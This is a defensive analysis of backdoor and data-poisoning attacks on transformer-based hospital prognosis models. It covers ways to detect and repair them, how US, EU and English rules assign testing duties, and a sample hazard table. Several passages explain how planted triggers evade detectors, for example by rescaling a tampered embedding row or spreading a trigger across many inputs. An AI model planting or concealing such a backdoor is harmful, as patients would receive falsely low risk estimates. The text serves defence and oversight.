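A simpler check, sorting the records by pattern, might have caught the attack, but the study does not report trying it. Every poisoned record had the same pattern across 816 cells, so sorting would have put them all in a single group. Two ordinary patients should almost never match so exactly unless their records are nearly empty. To catch a trigger that varied slightly between patients, a defender would also have to search for near-matches.

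Another method, spectral signatures, runs every training record through the trained model and compares the resulting internal vectors. The vectors of poisoned records often share an unusual direction, so the defender removes the records that lie furthest along it and retrains the model. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports that the method clearly separated poisoned from clean rows in tabular data.

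Newer results are much less encouraging. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested a more flexible attack, which can alter both numbers and categories, on five datasets. The attack evaded spectral signatures in more than 78% of cases, even under the settings least favourable to the attacker. Tables with categories resemble coded records more than images do, but neither study used event histories. Filtering with spectral signatures can also discard unusual clean records, which in a hospital might include those of the few patients with a rare disease.

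Privacy rules make these checks harder to organise. According to Abtahi and colleagues, US and European law both allow hospitals to analyse records for security purposes, but most institutions avoid searching identifiable patients' records for anomalies on a large scale because of the compliance risk.

### Inspecting the embedding table

A hospital that has the model's weights can measure the length of every row in the embedding table and list each code's nearest neighbours, the codes whose vectors point in the most similar directions. A medical coder can then review the lists. A kidney-disease code's row looks normal if its neighbours are other kidney diseases, but someone should investigate if they are codes for routine check-ups.

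Checking a row's length catches only crude tampering, because an attacker can rescale an altered row to its original length, as Yang and colleagues did. Checking its neighbours gives more information, but flagging the strangest 2% of a 4,509-token vocabulary would leave the hospital about 90 tokens to review, most of them probably rare codes that nobody had tampered with.

Comparing a model with a trusted earlier version makes the inspection much easier. If a supplier says that an update changed only the prediction head, the old and new embedding tables should be identical, and a program can find a single altered row in seconds. If the supplier fine-tuned the whole model, most rows will have changed a little. In most encoder models, the row for a code absent from the fine-tuning data should hardly have changed, so a large change there needs an explanation.

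After complete retraining, the hospital can compare each code's nearest neighbours in the old and new tables. Comparing the values directly does not work, because training starts from random numbers and two clean tables can have entirely different values. If a typical code keeps eight of its ten nearest neighbours and one code keeps none, that code is worth investigating.

All these inspections would miss an encoder backdoor like the one Shen and colleagues built.

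### Searching for a trigger

Checks on the whole model can find backdoors outside the embedding table. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on finding and removing backdoors in finished models. One group of methods, weight analysis, checks the parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of other models, but it is much less effective on large models.

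Trigger inversion searches for the smallest change that makes a model give a chosen result, such as "low risk", for many different inputs. That change should be large for a clean model, but for a backdoored one it may be only the trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, particularly on larger models, although it needs far more computation.

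For a prognosis model, the search would look for a short list of codes that lowers the estimated risk of almost any patient. A clinician could read this list directly, so it would be easier to understand than a recovered image trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 contest in which 100 people tried to identify triggers that one program had recovered from an image model, choosing from eight options each time. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time but an apple only 3%, which is worse than guessing.

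The clinician would still have to decide whether the list was suspicious. TrojAI found that models often develop "natural" trojans, which work like planted triggers but are shortcuts the model learned from ordinary data. A prognosis model might predict death for almost any patient with a palliative-care referral code. A trigger search would report that code, even though the prediction would often be correct.

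Backdoor detection methods developed for one type of data often fail on another. Tajalli and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-inversion tool, and Beatrix, which looks for unusual activity inside a model. Neither detected any of their backdoors in tabular models. A method based on how much each input feature mattered did much better in another test on non-image data, a TrojAI round on models that detect malicious PDF files. It separated tampered models from clean ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99.

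That method learned from a collection of clean and tampered models, and no comparable collection of event-history models seems to exist. A hospital could not easily build one, but a vendor or a public laboratory could. Until one exists, a negative result from a general-purpose detector is weak evidence that a prognosis model is clean.

Defenders who already know a trigger have better options. Reese and colleagues describe a test on 40 language models in which a simple classifier, trained on the models' internal vectors, detected when a backdoor was active. The average AUROC was 0.935 when they used the best layer for each backdoor. The classifier needed examples containing the trigger, so it could not have found an unknown backdoor. A hospital that had discovered a backdoor could use such a classifier as an alarm until it replaced the model.

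### Changing one code at a time

Testing a model code by code requires no access to its weights. The tester takes a patient's history, adds or removes one code, and compares the model's risk estimates before and after the change. Suppose a model with a logistic prediction head gives the 46-year-old woman from the earlier example a 27% risk of admission to intensive care. The invented results below include the change in the head's weighted sum, which the head converts into a probability.

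| Change to her history | Estimated risk | Change in weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0 |
| Remove metformin | 26% | −0.05 |
| Remove the lactate test and its result | 18% | −0.52 |
| Add chronic kidney disease | 34% | +0.33 |
| Add an old wrist fracture | 27% | 0 |
| Add a rare, harmless skin condition | 2% | −2.90 |

Most of these changes make sense. Kidney disease makes a severe infection more dangerous, and doctors order lactate tests when they are worried. But there is no medical reason for the skin condition to lower the risk from 27% to 2%.

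The weighted sum is a better measure than the percentage because a small risk can fall by only a small number of percentage points. In a patient with a 1% risk, the same change of −2.90 would lower the estimate to about 0.06%, which is less than one percentage point. The test patients should include people at high risk, to reveal codes that wrongly lower the estimate, and people at low risk, to reveal codes that wrongly raise it.

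The tester then makes the same change to many other patients' records. If the skin code lowers the sum by about 2.9 in nearly all of them, however ill the patients are, the model may have a backdoor. The effect could also be innocent, perhaps because only ten training patients had the code and all ten were healthy people visiting a clinic. The supplier should be able to say how many training patients had it. Whatever the cause, the hospital should not rely on the model for patients with that code.

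An inserted diagnosis code may have a different effect if it is dated yesterday rather than five years ago, and some triggers work only when they appear several times. Testing every code at two dates, with one copy and with three, would quadruple the 4.5 million predictions calculated earlier to about 18 million.

When the trigger is a combination of codes, it can be easier to find by removing codes from patient records than by adding them. To find a two-code trigger by adding codes, the tester has to try the right pair out of millions. But if a real patient already has both codes, removing either one deactivates the backdoor and the estimate changes sharply. The tester should remove all copies of a code at once, because any remaining copy could keep the backdoor active.

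This removal test needs at most 337 extra predictions for a history of the median length, 337 tokens, so testing 5,000 patients would take about 1.7 million. It can find a trigger only if the sample includes someone who has it. A hospital could reduce this problem by running the test on every new patient, perhaps once a day, and looking for estimates that depend almost entirely on one unexpected code.

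### Repairing a model

Once a hospital suspects a backdoor, the quickest response is to stop using the affected estimates and return to an earlier version of the model that it has good reason to trust. Repairing the model is less certain to work. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

Fine-tuning on clean local data is the easiest repair for many hospitals, but some backdoors have survived it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can even activate a dormant backdoor in an image model. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests after any fine-tuning.

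Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little on clean data, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. Fine-pruning combines this with further training. In experiments on tabular data by Tajalli and colleagues, fine-pruning failed to stop the attack in more than 75% of cases.

TrojAI compared simple pruning with two newer methods on image classifiers. One newer method rejects suspicious inputs, and the other corrects the network's internal activity when it processes them.

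| Repair | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, untampered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters because a hospital may try to repair a model that has no backdoor. Pruning left such models with an accuracy of only 51%. Rejecting inputs did less harm, but in a hospital each rejection would leave a patient without a risk estimate.

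The two newer methods learned from 288 image classifiers, half of them backdoored, and from examples of poisoned images. They also used 300 clean reference images. In a separate test, replacing the reference images with ones from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%. A hospital could supply clean patient histories, but it would not have a collection of backdoored prognosis models.

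Khan and colleagues tested prompt repair on medical images. After the repair, the median attack success rate across 12 combinations of model and dataset was about 40%. The paper gives no comparable rate for untampered prompts, so some of these apparent successes may be ordinary errors. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the repair left a lower attack success rate than four image-processing methods, such as blurring and compression. Those methods have no obvious equivalent for medical codes.

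TrojAI summarises a repair in one number, called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A₀* − *A₁*)/*A₀* × *C₁*/*C₀*

*A* is the attack success rate, *C* is clean accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If the attack success rate falls from 98% to 40% and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, fidelity is about 0.58. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but cut accuracy from 90% to 52% would have the same score. Accuracy is also a poor measure when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients die, a repair that made the model predict survival for everyone would leave accuracy at 98% and remove any backdoor that causes false alarms, so its fidelity would be close to 1. For a prognosis model, a hospital should report the attack success rate, AUROC, AUPRC and calibration separately.

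Replacing the vectors of rare codes is a more targeted repair. A hospital that has the model's weights could replace the vector for a rare complication of diabetes with the average of the vectors for related complications. This would remove a backdoor that consisted only of the altered vector. The model would also lose anything specific it had learned about the complication, although it may have learned little from a handful of patients. A backdoor that used common codes would survive the change, and one in the encoder might too.

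Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor only if the new training data, software and code maps are clean. Repeating the original training on the same poisoned records would probably produce the same backdoor. A hospital without enough data to retrain a foundation model could train a simpler model on its own patients. The simpler model would not necessarily be less accurate. In a comparison by Hegselmann and colleagues, decision trees using event counts slightly outscored the foundation model on Stanford patients.

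### Whether simpler models are safer

Simple models are easier to inspect. A logistic regression based on code counts has one weight per code, and that weight applies to every patient. Staff could sort all 4,509 weights in a spreadsheet and ask a clinician about those largest in magnitude. The harmless skin condition from the example would stand out with a weight of −2.90. The model also cannot give a pair of codes any effect beyond their separate effects.

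But simple models still learn backdoors, as both studies by Joe and colleagues showed for linear models. Tajalli and colleagues attacked models including XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, with a success rate close to 100% in most tests.

Reading the weights may not reveal a backdoor that uses many inputs. Suppose a missing-value trigger adds 6 to the weighted sum, spread evenly over 400 cells. Each cell then contributes only 0.015, which would look normal in a list of weights. Inspection works better when the model has few inputs and each has a clear medical meaning.

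Abtahi and colleagues recommend building medical knowledge into models as limits on their outputs. They describe Dynasmile, a dental system that converts video of a smile into 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements, so that software or a clinician can spot an anatomically impossible result. Such limits would help less in prognosis, because a false risk estimate can still be a possible value. If a model reports a 2% risk for a patient whose true risk is 27%, no one could detect the error from the number alone.

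### Using several models together

An ensemble combines several models' predictions of the same outcome. If four untampered models gave a patient a 68% risk and a tampered one gave 1.4%, as in the earlier four-code example, the average would be about 55%, well above a 20% alert threshold. This protection depends on the other models not having the same backdoor.

Hospitals could also use disagreement between models as a warning. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models from different vendors, or old and new versions of one model, and asking staff to investigate unusual patterns of disagreement. They say the idea has not been validated, and they have not measured its cost or how many false alarms it would cause.

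Ordinary disagreements between models could hide the few caused by tampering. Abtahi and colleagues note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If prognosis models disagreed on 4% of admissions, a hospital with 200 admissions a day would have about 2,900 disagreements a year. A backdoor that affected one patient in 10,000 would account for about seven of them.

Reviewing the cases one by one would probably not reveal the backdoor. Grouping them by diagnosis might, if one vendor's model gave all seven patients a much lower risk than the other models did and the patients shared a rare code. This comparison would work only if the models were built separately and did not share a faulty component such as a code map.

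## What regulations and safety standards require

Laws and safety standards divide the testing of a prognosis model between its supplier and the hospital that uses it, and this division is changing. In July 2026, the European Union postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI. In October, the United States repealed the rule that made vendors of electronic health record software disclose how their predictive tools work.

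The table lists the main rules. In most of them, "manufacturer" or "provider" means whoever develops the tool, which can be a hospital.

| Rule | Prognosis tools covered | Who bears the duty | Poisoning, tampering or supplied components |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical-device law | Software that fails any of four exemption criteria | Manufacturer | A list of software components; poisoning only in draft guidance |
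| US certification of record systems, until 28 December 2026 | Predictive tools supplied with a certified system | Developer of the record system | Security in general |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Tools that support decisions about patients | Hospital | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Emergency triage systems and most medical-device AI | Mostly the provider, partly the hospital | All three |
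| EU medical-device law | Software with a medical purpose, including prognosis | Manufacturer | IT security in general |
| DCB0129 (England) | Health IT systems | Manufacturer | Not mentioned |
| DCB0160 (England) | Health IT systems | Hospital | Not mentioned |

### When US law treats a model as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. A tool is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

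- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

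A model that reads codes and laboratory results probably meets the first two criteria, though one connected to a continuous heart monitor may not. The fourth criterion is difficult for a transformer to meet. A clinician can check a score that adds points for age and lactate, but can't check an ETHOS estimate the same way, because it is the share of simulated futures in which the outcome occurs. A list of influential codes would not show how the encoder combined them.

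A transformer is therefore more likely to count as a device than a logistic regression with a few visible inputs. But the fourth criterion requires only that a clinician be able to follow the model's reasoning, so a logistic regression with a backdoor could still meet it.

Whether FDA regulates sepsis alerts as devices is less clear than it was. Its 2022 guidance listed software that warns clinicians of sepsis as an example of a device, partly because decisions about sepsis are urgent. According to National Law Review's commentary on the 2026 version, FDA no longer treats time-critical use as a reason to fail the third criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports the same change and says FDA also dropped the level of automation from this part of its analysis. But Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* still tells companies to expect device regulation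 if their software issues time-critical directives.

These summaries are compatible if urgency still matters under the fourth criterion, since a clinician who has to act within minutes cannot review much. A hospital can ask the vendor to state in writing whether a sepsis alert is exempt or has been reviewed by FDA, and should not assume either.

### What a device manufacturer has to show FDA

If a model is a medical device and can connect to the internet, its manufacturer normally has cybersecurity duties under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, show that it can supply security updates, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

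The list of software components that the statute requires helps when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used software library, because the manufacturer can look up which products contain the library. It is much less useful against the attacks on the encoding layer described earlier, because the statute does not mention model weights, embedding tables or code maps. Two copies of a model could have identical lists even if someone had altered a row of the embedding table in one of them.

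FDA also lets manufacturers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they could create. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a prediction head every year on each hospital's patients and release the new version only if its AUROC and calibration stay within set limits. It could then make those updates without a new application. Switching to a different encoder would probably fall outside such a plan.

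FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the lifecycle of AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model evasion and the theft of information from models among the risks that manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, and none of this applies to software that meets the four exemption criteria.

### The end of mandatory model cards in US record systems

Until the end of 2026, a separate federal rule covered many of the tools that device law exempts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare incentive programme, and 99% of them had it in 2024.

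ONC's HTI-1 rule, the first in its current series, covered predictive tools that developers supplied as part of a certified system. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) reproduces the definition, which includes any technology that supports decisions using relationships learned from training or example data. The definition covers both logistic regressions and transformers, whether or not FDA considers the tool a device.

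From January 2025, developers had to give users a list of 31 facts about each tool, often called a model card. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how the developer had validated it and how it would be monitored. Developers also had to analyse and reduce risks, including risks to robustness and security. The rule did not mention poisoning or backdoors, and a model card would not reveal either. After an incident, though, the card could serve as a basic record of where the tool and its training data came from.

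In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model cards as part of a rule known as HTI-5, and the whole proposal received more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association wanted ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October 2026. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still abolishes the cards. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that the disclosure and risk-management requirements both end on 28 December 2026.

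ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) replies that the cards' real readers were the hospital committees that choose and oversee software, a point some commenters also made to ONC. This argument is persuasive because a description of the training data is useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the model, but not to a nurse responding to an alert. ONC's evidence about clinicians does not show how often committees used the cards.

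Nonalgorithmic also claims that no federal rule currently requires developers to monitor a predictive tool after deployment. The claim is too broad, because manufacturers of FDA-regulated devices still have duties after release. For exempt tools, the remaining federal duty falls mainly on the hospital. Under the nondiscrimination rule for health programmes, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This rule could lead a hospital to examine uneven results by age, such as those at Tufts, but it does not require the hospital to check for tampering.

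ONC kept its privacy and security criteria for record systems, which cover functions such as user authentication and audit logs. These functions make it harder to alter a chart unnoticed, but the criteria do not cover what happens inside a model.

### The EU AI Act and medical-device law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses attacks on models more explicitly than the other rules do. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and requires providers to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, systems must have protections against manipulation of the training data, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The provision on pretrained components would cover a backdoored encoder like the one Shen and colleagues built.

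Article 15 also covers a failure that can happen without an attacker. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. This can happen when a hospital retrains a model on the records of patients whose treatment the model has already changed.

The article sets no maximum attack success rate and does not require a particular test. One provider could search for triggers code by code while another only verifies file hashes, and both could claim to have taken appropriate measures. Standards bodies and assessors will have to decide which measures are sufficient.

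Under the EU's AI Act, a prognosis model can count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, or if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes triaging emergency patients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation names prediction and prognosis as medical purposes, and it puts most software that informs treatment decisions in a class that needs outside assessment.

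The original deadline for most high-risk duties was August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

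Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the duties will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes substantially after the relevant date, and that the regulation does not define a substantial change. A new encoder would probably count, but it is less clear whether retraining a prediction head every year would. A vendor could therefore sell a model in July 2028 and argue for years that Article 15 does not apply to it.

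In the meantime, medical-device law applies. It requires manufacturers to manage risks, validate their software and protect it against unauthorised access, but does not mention poisoning. Its relationship with the AI Act could change again. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the final text, called the treatment of medical devices a partial compromise, unlike that of machinery.

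Hospitals that use a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must also ensure that the data are relevant and representative for the intended use. A hospital whose data feed sent creatinine values in the wrong unit would plausibly breach this duty, even if the model had no faults.

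### Clinical safety standards in England

In England, the safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other organisations that deploy them. Both standards have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and cover ordinary record software as well as AI.

Under each standard, the organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The organisation keeps a log of hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and records what it has done to reduce the risk. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The hospital can build on the manufacturer's safety case but needs its own, because some hazards depend on local conditions, such as who receives an alert at night.

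The 2018 editions of these standards do not mention machine learning, poisoning or backdoors. A safety officer could still log "the model underestimates the risk of sepsis" as a hazard and list a tampered encoder among its causes, but only if they know such attacks exist. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital starting a safety case should first check which edition applies.

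Medical-device law applies alongside these standards. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older European directives, mention diagnosis, monitoring and treatment in their definition of a device, but not prediction or prognosis. A prognosis tool that guides treatment can still qualify as a device. Many kinds of software fall into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own compliance, although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has planned to move some of them into higher classes.

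The MHRA tests regulatory questions about AI devices with selected companies through its AI Airlock programme. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Neither step in itself created a duty to test for tampering. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, and they could help reveal a harmful model if hospitals recognise and report its errors.

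### A local prediction head on a vendor's encoder

Suppose a vendor sells a pretrained encoder as a general component, without claiming a medical purpose. A hospital trains a logistic regression on the encoder's vectors for its own patients to estimate the risk of sepsis, and displays the result on its wards. The table shows who would probably have to do each check.

| Check | United States | European Union | England |
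|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder free of tampering at delivery | No one clearly | The hospital if the tool is high-risk, with help from the vendor; otherwise no one clearly | The hospital, if it identifies tampering as a hazard |
| Whole tool accurate on local patients | The hospital, if the tool is a device and FDA treats the hospital as its manufacturer | The hospital | The hospital |
| Whole tool retested after an encoder update | As above | The hospital | The hospital |
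| Training records free of poisoning | No one clearly | As for the encoder | No one clearly |

In the United States, a hospital that builds a prognosis tool on a vendor's encoder may have made a medical device, because clinicians cannot easily review what the encoder's output vector means. The vendor would have few direct duties, since FDA's quality rules apply to finished devices and generally exempt companies that make only components. Federal law also exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but it is uncertain how far that protects a hospital that uses a model on every ward. If the tool is not a device, no federal rule requires a test of its accuracy before use.

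The old model-card rule would not have closed this gap, because it required health-record vendors to disclose information only about tools they supplied, and not about a prediction head that the hospital trained.

EU law places more responsibility on the hospital, which can make a device for its own use without an outside assessment if it meets the general safety requirements, documents its work and justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The AI Act's device category covers only products that need an outside assessment, so a tool made under this exemption may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 15 of the Act would not apply.

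If the hospital used the same tool to triage emergency patients, the tool would probably be high-risk under the separate list, and the hospital would be its provider. The vendor would then have to agree in writing to supply the information and technical access the hospital needs to comply. The AI Act exempts most suppliers of free, open-source components from this duty. A hospital that downloaded its encoder from a public repository could therefore have all the duties of a provider without any supplier being required to help it comply.

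If a vendor sells a complete medical device and a hospital replaces its prediction head, the hospital can take on the manufacturer's duties under EU law if the change is enough to affect the device's compliance. The vendor's test results would no longer apply to the modified device, because they came from a different head.

In England, the hospital both makes and deploys the tool, so it would need to follow both DCB0129 and DCB0160. The encoder's vendor may have no duty under either standard if it sells only a component. The hospital's safety officer would then have to assess an encoder that the hospital did not build and may not be able to inspect.

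Responsibility for the encoder is the hardest to assign because the vendor does not know what the hospital's head will predict, and the hospital may be unable to inspect the encoder's weights. A contract could require the vendor to test the encoder with several trial heads and the hospital to test the finished tool, but none of these rules requires that arrangement.

### Would more duties overburden small hospitals?

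Opponents of stricter rules can argue that much of the cost of testing is fixed. A hospital with 50 beds needs almost as much expertise to evaluate a sepsis model as one with 1,000, and it may not employ a data scientist. If required to test every model and document the results, it might drop a useful tool or sign forms that no one on its staff was qualified to complete. ONC made a similar argument about developers, saying compliance costs discouraged investment.

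According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that removing standard disclosures shifts the work of vetting AI onto them. Requiring vendors to document their models can reduce the total work. For example, if a vendor spent 100 hours documenting a model, 731 hospitals could use the result, whereas they would spend 7,310 hours in total if each took ten hours to get the same facts from the vendor.

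Hospitals are also unlikely to save money in return for the extra work. HHS, the department that includes ONC, estimates savings of about $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole. However, Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC itself expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update. A large hospital system could probably insist on this, but a small independent hospital has less bargaining power.

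The argument about fixed costs is stronger for local testing, which a vendor's documents cannot replace. Suppose a small hospital sees 30 sepsis cases a year and its model flags 18 of them, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%, so a legal duty to test would create paperwork but reveal little about how well the model detects sepsis. Ten similar hospitals could pool their cases to reach 300, which would narrow the range to about 54% to 66%. Letting small hospitals meet the duty through a shared test would cost each of them less and give a more reliable estimate, though each would still have to check its own data feeds and code maps.

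## What a clinical safety assessment would need to check

A safety assessment must cover one product in one setting, because the same wrong estimate can be harmless in one use and deadly in another. In this invented example, a vendor supplies a pretrained encoder as a set of files, and a hospital runs it unchanged on its own computers. The hospital has trained its own prediction head, a logistic regression, to estimate the risk that a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

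### Intended use and the harm from a wrong alert

The tool is for adults on general wards, not for children, emergency or intensive-care patients, or people receiving end-of-life care. It recalculates each patient's risk every hour and alerts a rapid-response nurse if the risk is 10% or higher. The nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor.

Staff may not use a low estimate to skip a check or delay a referral. This limits the harm an attacker can do, because a patient with a falsely low estimate loses an extra warning but still gets normal care. If the hospital let staff skip overnight checks on patients with low estimates, the same tampering would also make the patient miss those checks.

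According to *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, 3% to 5% of patients outside intensive care deteriorate to the point of death or transfer to intensive care. In a hospital that treats 20,000 ward patients a year, a rate of 4% would mean 800 such patients. If a prognosis tool flags 60% of them and one in five flagged patients is a true case, it produces 480 correct alerts and 1,920 false ones a year, and misses 320 patients. Nurses would answer six or seven alerts a day in total, about five of them false.

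A missed alert can delay treatment by hours, while a false one takes a nurse away from other patients and may lead to unnecessary tests or antibiotics. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* suggests that early-warning scores are most useful when staff are unsure about a patient's condition and when late or wrong care could do harm. A correct alert therefore adds little if doctors are already treating the patient.

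### The hazard table

| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered record | Someone enters a false code or measurement | Missed or false alert for one patient | Access limits, audit log | Sample of chart changes checked against their sources | Records manager |
| Wrong unit | A new laboratory feed sends µmol/L instead of mg/dL | Wrong estimates for every patient tested | Software blocks results it cannot convert | The same result in both units gives the same token | Laboratory IT lead |
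| Dropped codes | The hospital adopts codes that the encoder lacks | Missed alerts for patients with those codes | Daily count of dropped events | Counts from a silent trial | Data manager |
| Tampered vector | Someone edits a rare code's row in the embedding table | Missed alerts for patients with that code | Hash check at every start, code-by-code test | Hash log, results for every code | Vendor before delivery, hospital IT security afterwards |
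| Tampered encoder | Someone plants a backdoor during pretraining | Missed alerts for patients with a certain combination of codes | Attack tests by outsiders, code-removal test on current patients | Testers' report on this version | Vendor |
| Silent update | Someone replaces the encoder without retraining the head | Wrong estimates for most patients | Locked versions, weekly run of fixed test histories | Identical answers each week | Hospital IT lead |
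| Ignored alert | Too many false alerts, or nobody free to respond | Late treatment despite a correct estimate | A named nurse on every shift | Response times, day and night | Chief nurse |
| Trusted silence | Staff assume that a patient without an alert is safe | Staff miss a decline they would otherwise have noticed | Normal checks continue | Simulation in which alerts fail to appear | Clinical safety officer |

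Each row needs an owner because a wrong estimate can pass through several organisations before it harms someone. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, using the example of a sepsis treatment system, argues that current ways of assigning responsibility for harm have not adjusted to decisions made with AI. In the invented hospital, the vendor is responsible for the encoder as delivered, and hospital IT security is responsible for any later changes. Without this division, each could assume the other was checking the files.

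To rank the hazards, the hospital can estimate the likelihood of a wrong unit from past faults in its data feeds. No comparable record exists for a tampered vector, so any estimate would be a guess, and a low one could put the hazard at the bottom of the list. The hospital could instead ask who has enough access to tamper with a vector and how long the change would take to detect. A wrong unit might cause an unusual number of alerts within days, but a changed vector for a rare code could go unnoticed for years.

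The last two hazards can harm patients even if the model works as designed. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* reports that hospitals have often introduced deterioration tools without improving patient outcomes. It cites as a success the Advanced Alert Monitor, which it says combined predictions with a dedicated surveillance team and a set follow-up procedure. It is impossible to tell from one success which part made the difference, but it is a good reason to assess the nurse's response along with the model.

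### Why average accuracy cannot settle the security question

Suppose a backdoor responds to a code found in one patient in 10,000. The chance that a random sample of *n* patients includes nobody with the code is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

With a sample of 5,000 patients, the chance of including no such patient is the 61% mentioned earlier. The hospital needs a sample of about 30,000 to reduce that chance to 5%, and so have a 95% chance of including at least one.

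Including one such patient would hardly change the AUROC. If 200 of the 5,000 test patients deteriorate, the AUROC is calculated from 960,000 pairs, each made up of one of these patients and one of the 4,800 who do not deteriorate. Moving one deteriorating patient from the highest score to the lowest reverses 4,800 of these pairs, or 0.5%, so an AUROC of 0.850 would fall to 0.845. In a sample of this size, chance alone can shift the AUROC by about 0.03 in either direction.

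That is also the worst case, because most patients with the code would not have deteriorated, and a falsely low score for one of them would slightly raise the AUROC. The sample can show the backdoor causing a missed alert only if it includes a patient who has the code and deteriorates. If patients with the code deteriorate as often as everyone else, one patient in 250,000 meets both conditions. A sample would need about 750,000 patients, or 37 years of admissions at this hospital, for a 95% chance of including one. Staff would then have one missed case to explain, when the system already misses 320 a year.

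The code-by-code test described earlier avoids the problem because it adds the code being tested to every test patient's record. Local validation is still necessary to measure how the tool performs for ordinary patients, but only deliberate tests can provide useful evidence about rare triggers.

### The evidence to demand

| Evidence | Satisfactory result | What only the vendor can supply |
|---|---|---|
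| Component provenance | A documented origin and a matching hash for every file | Training-data sources, list of changes, signed hashes |
| Code-map and unit tests | Known test entries produce the expected tokens | The intended token for each code and unit |
| Local validation | Acceptable AUROC, AUPRC, sensitivity and calibration, overall and by subgroup | Whether the test patients were in the pretraining data |
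| Single-code tests | No large effect without a medical reason | How many training patients had each code |
| Silent trial | Live results close to those from stored records | Nothing |
| Attack tests by outsiders | No unexplained trigger, from testers who can find planted ones | Permission to test, if the contract restricts it |
| Monitoring | A limit and a named person for each measure | Notice of faults found at other hospitals |
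| Rollback | A timed rehearsal that restored the old version | Older versions, if the hospital did not save them |
| Fallback | Staff worked safely through a planned shutdown | Nothing |

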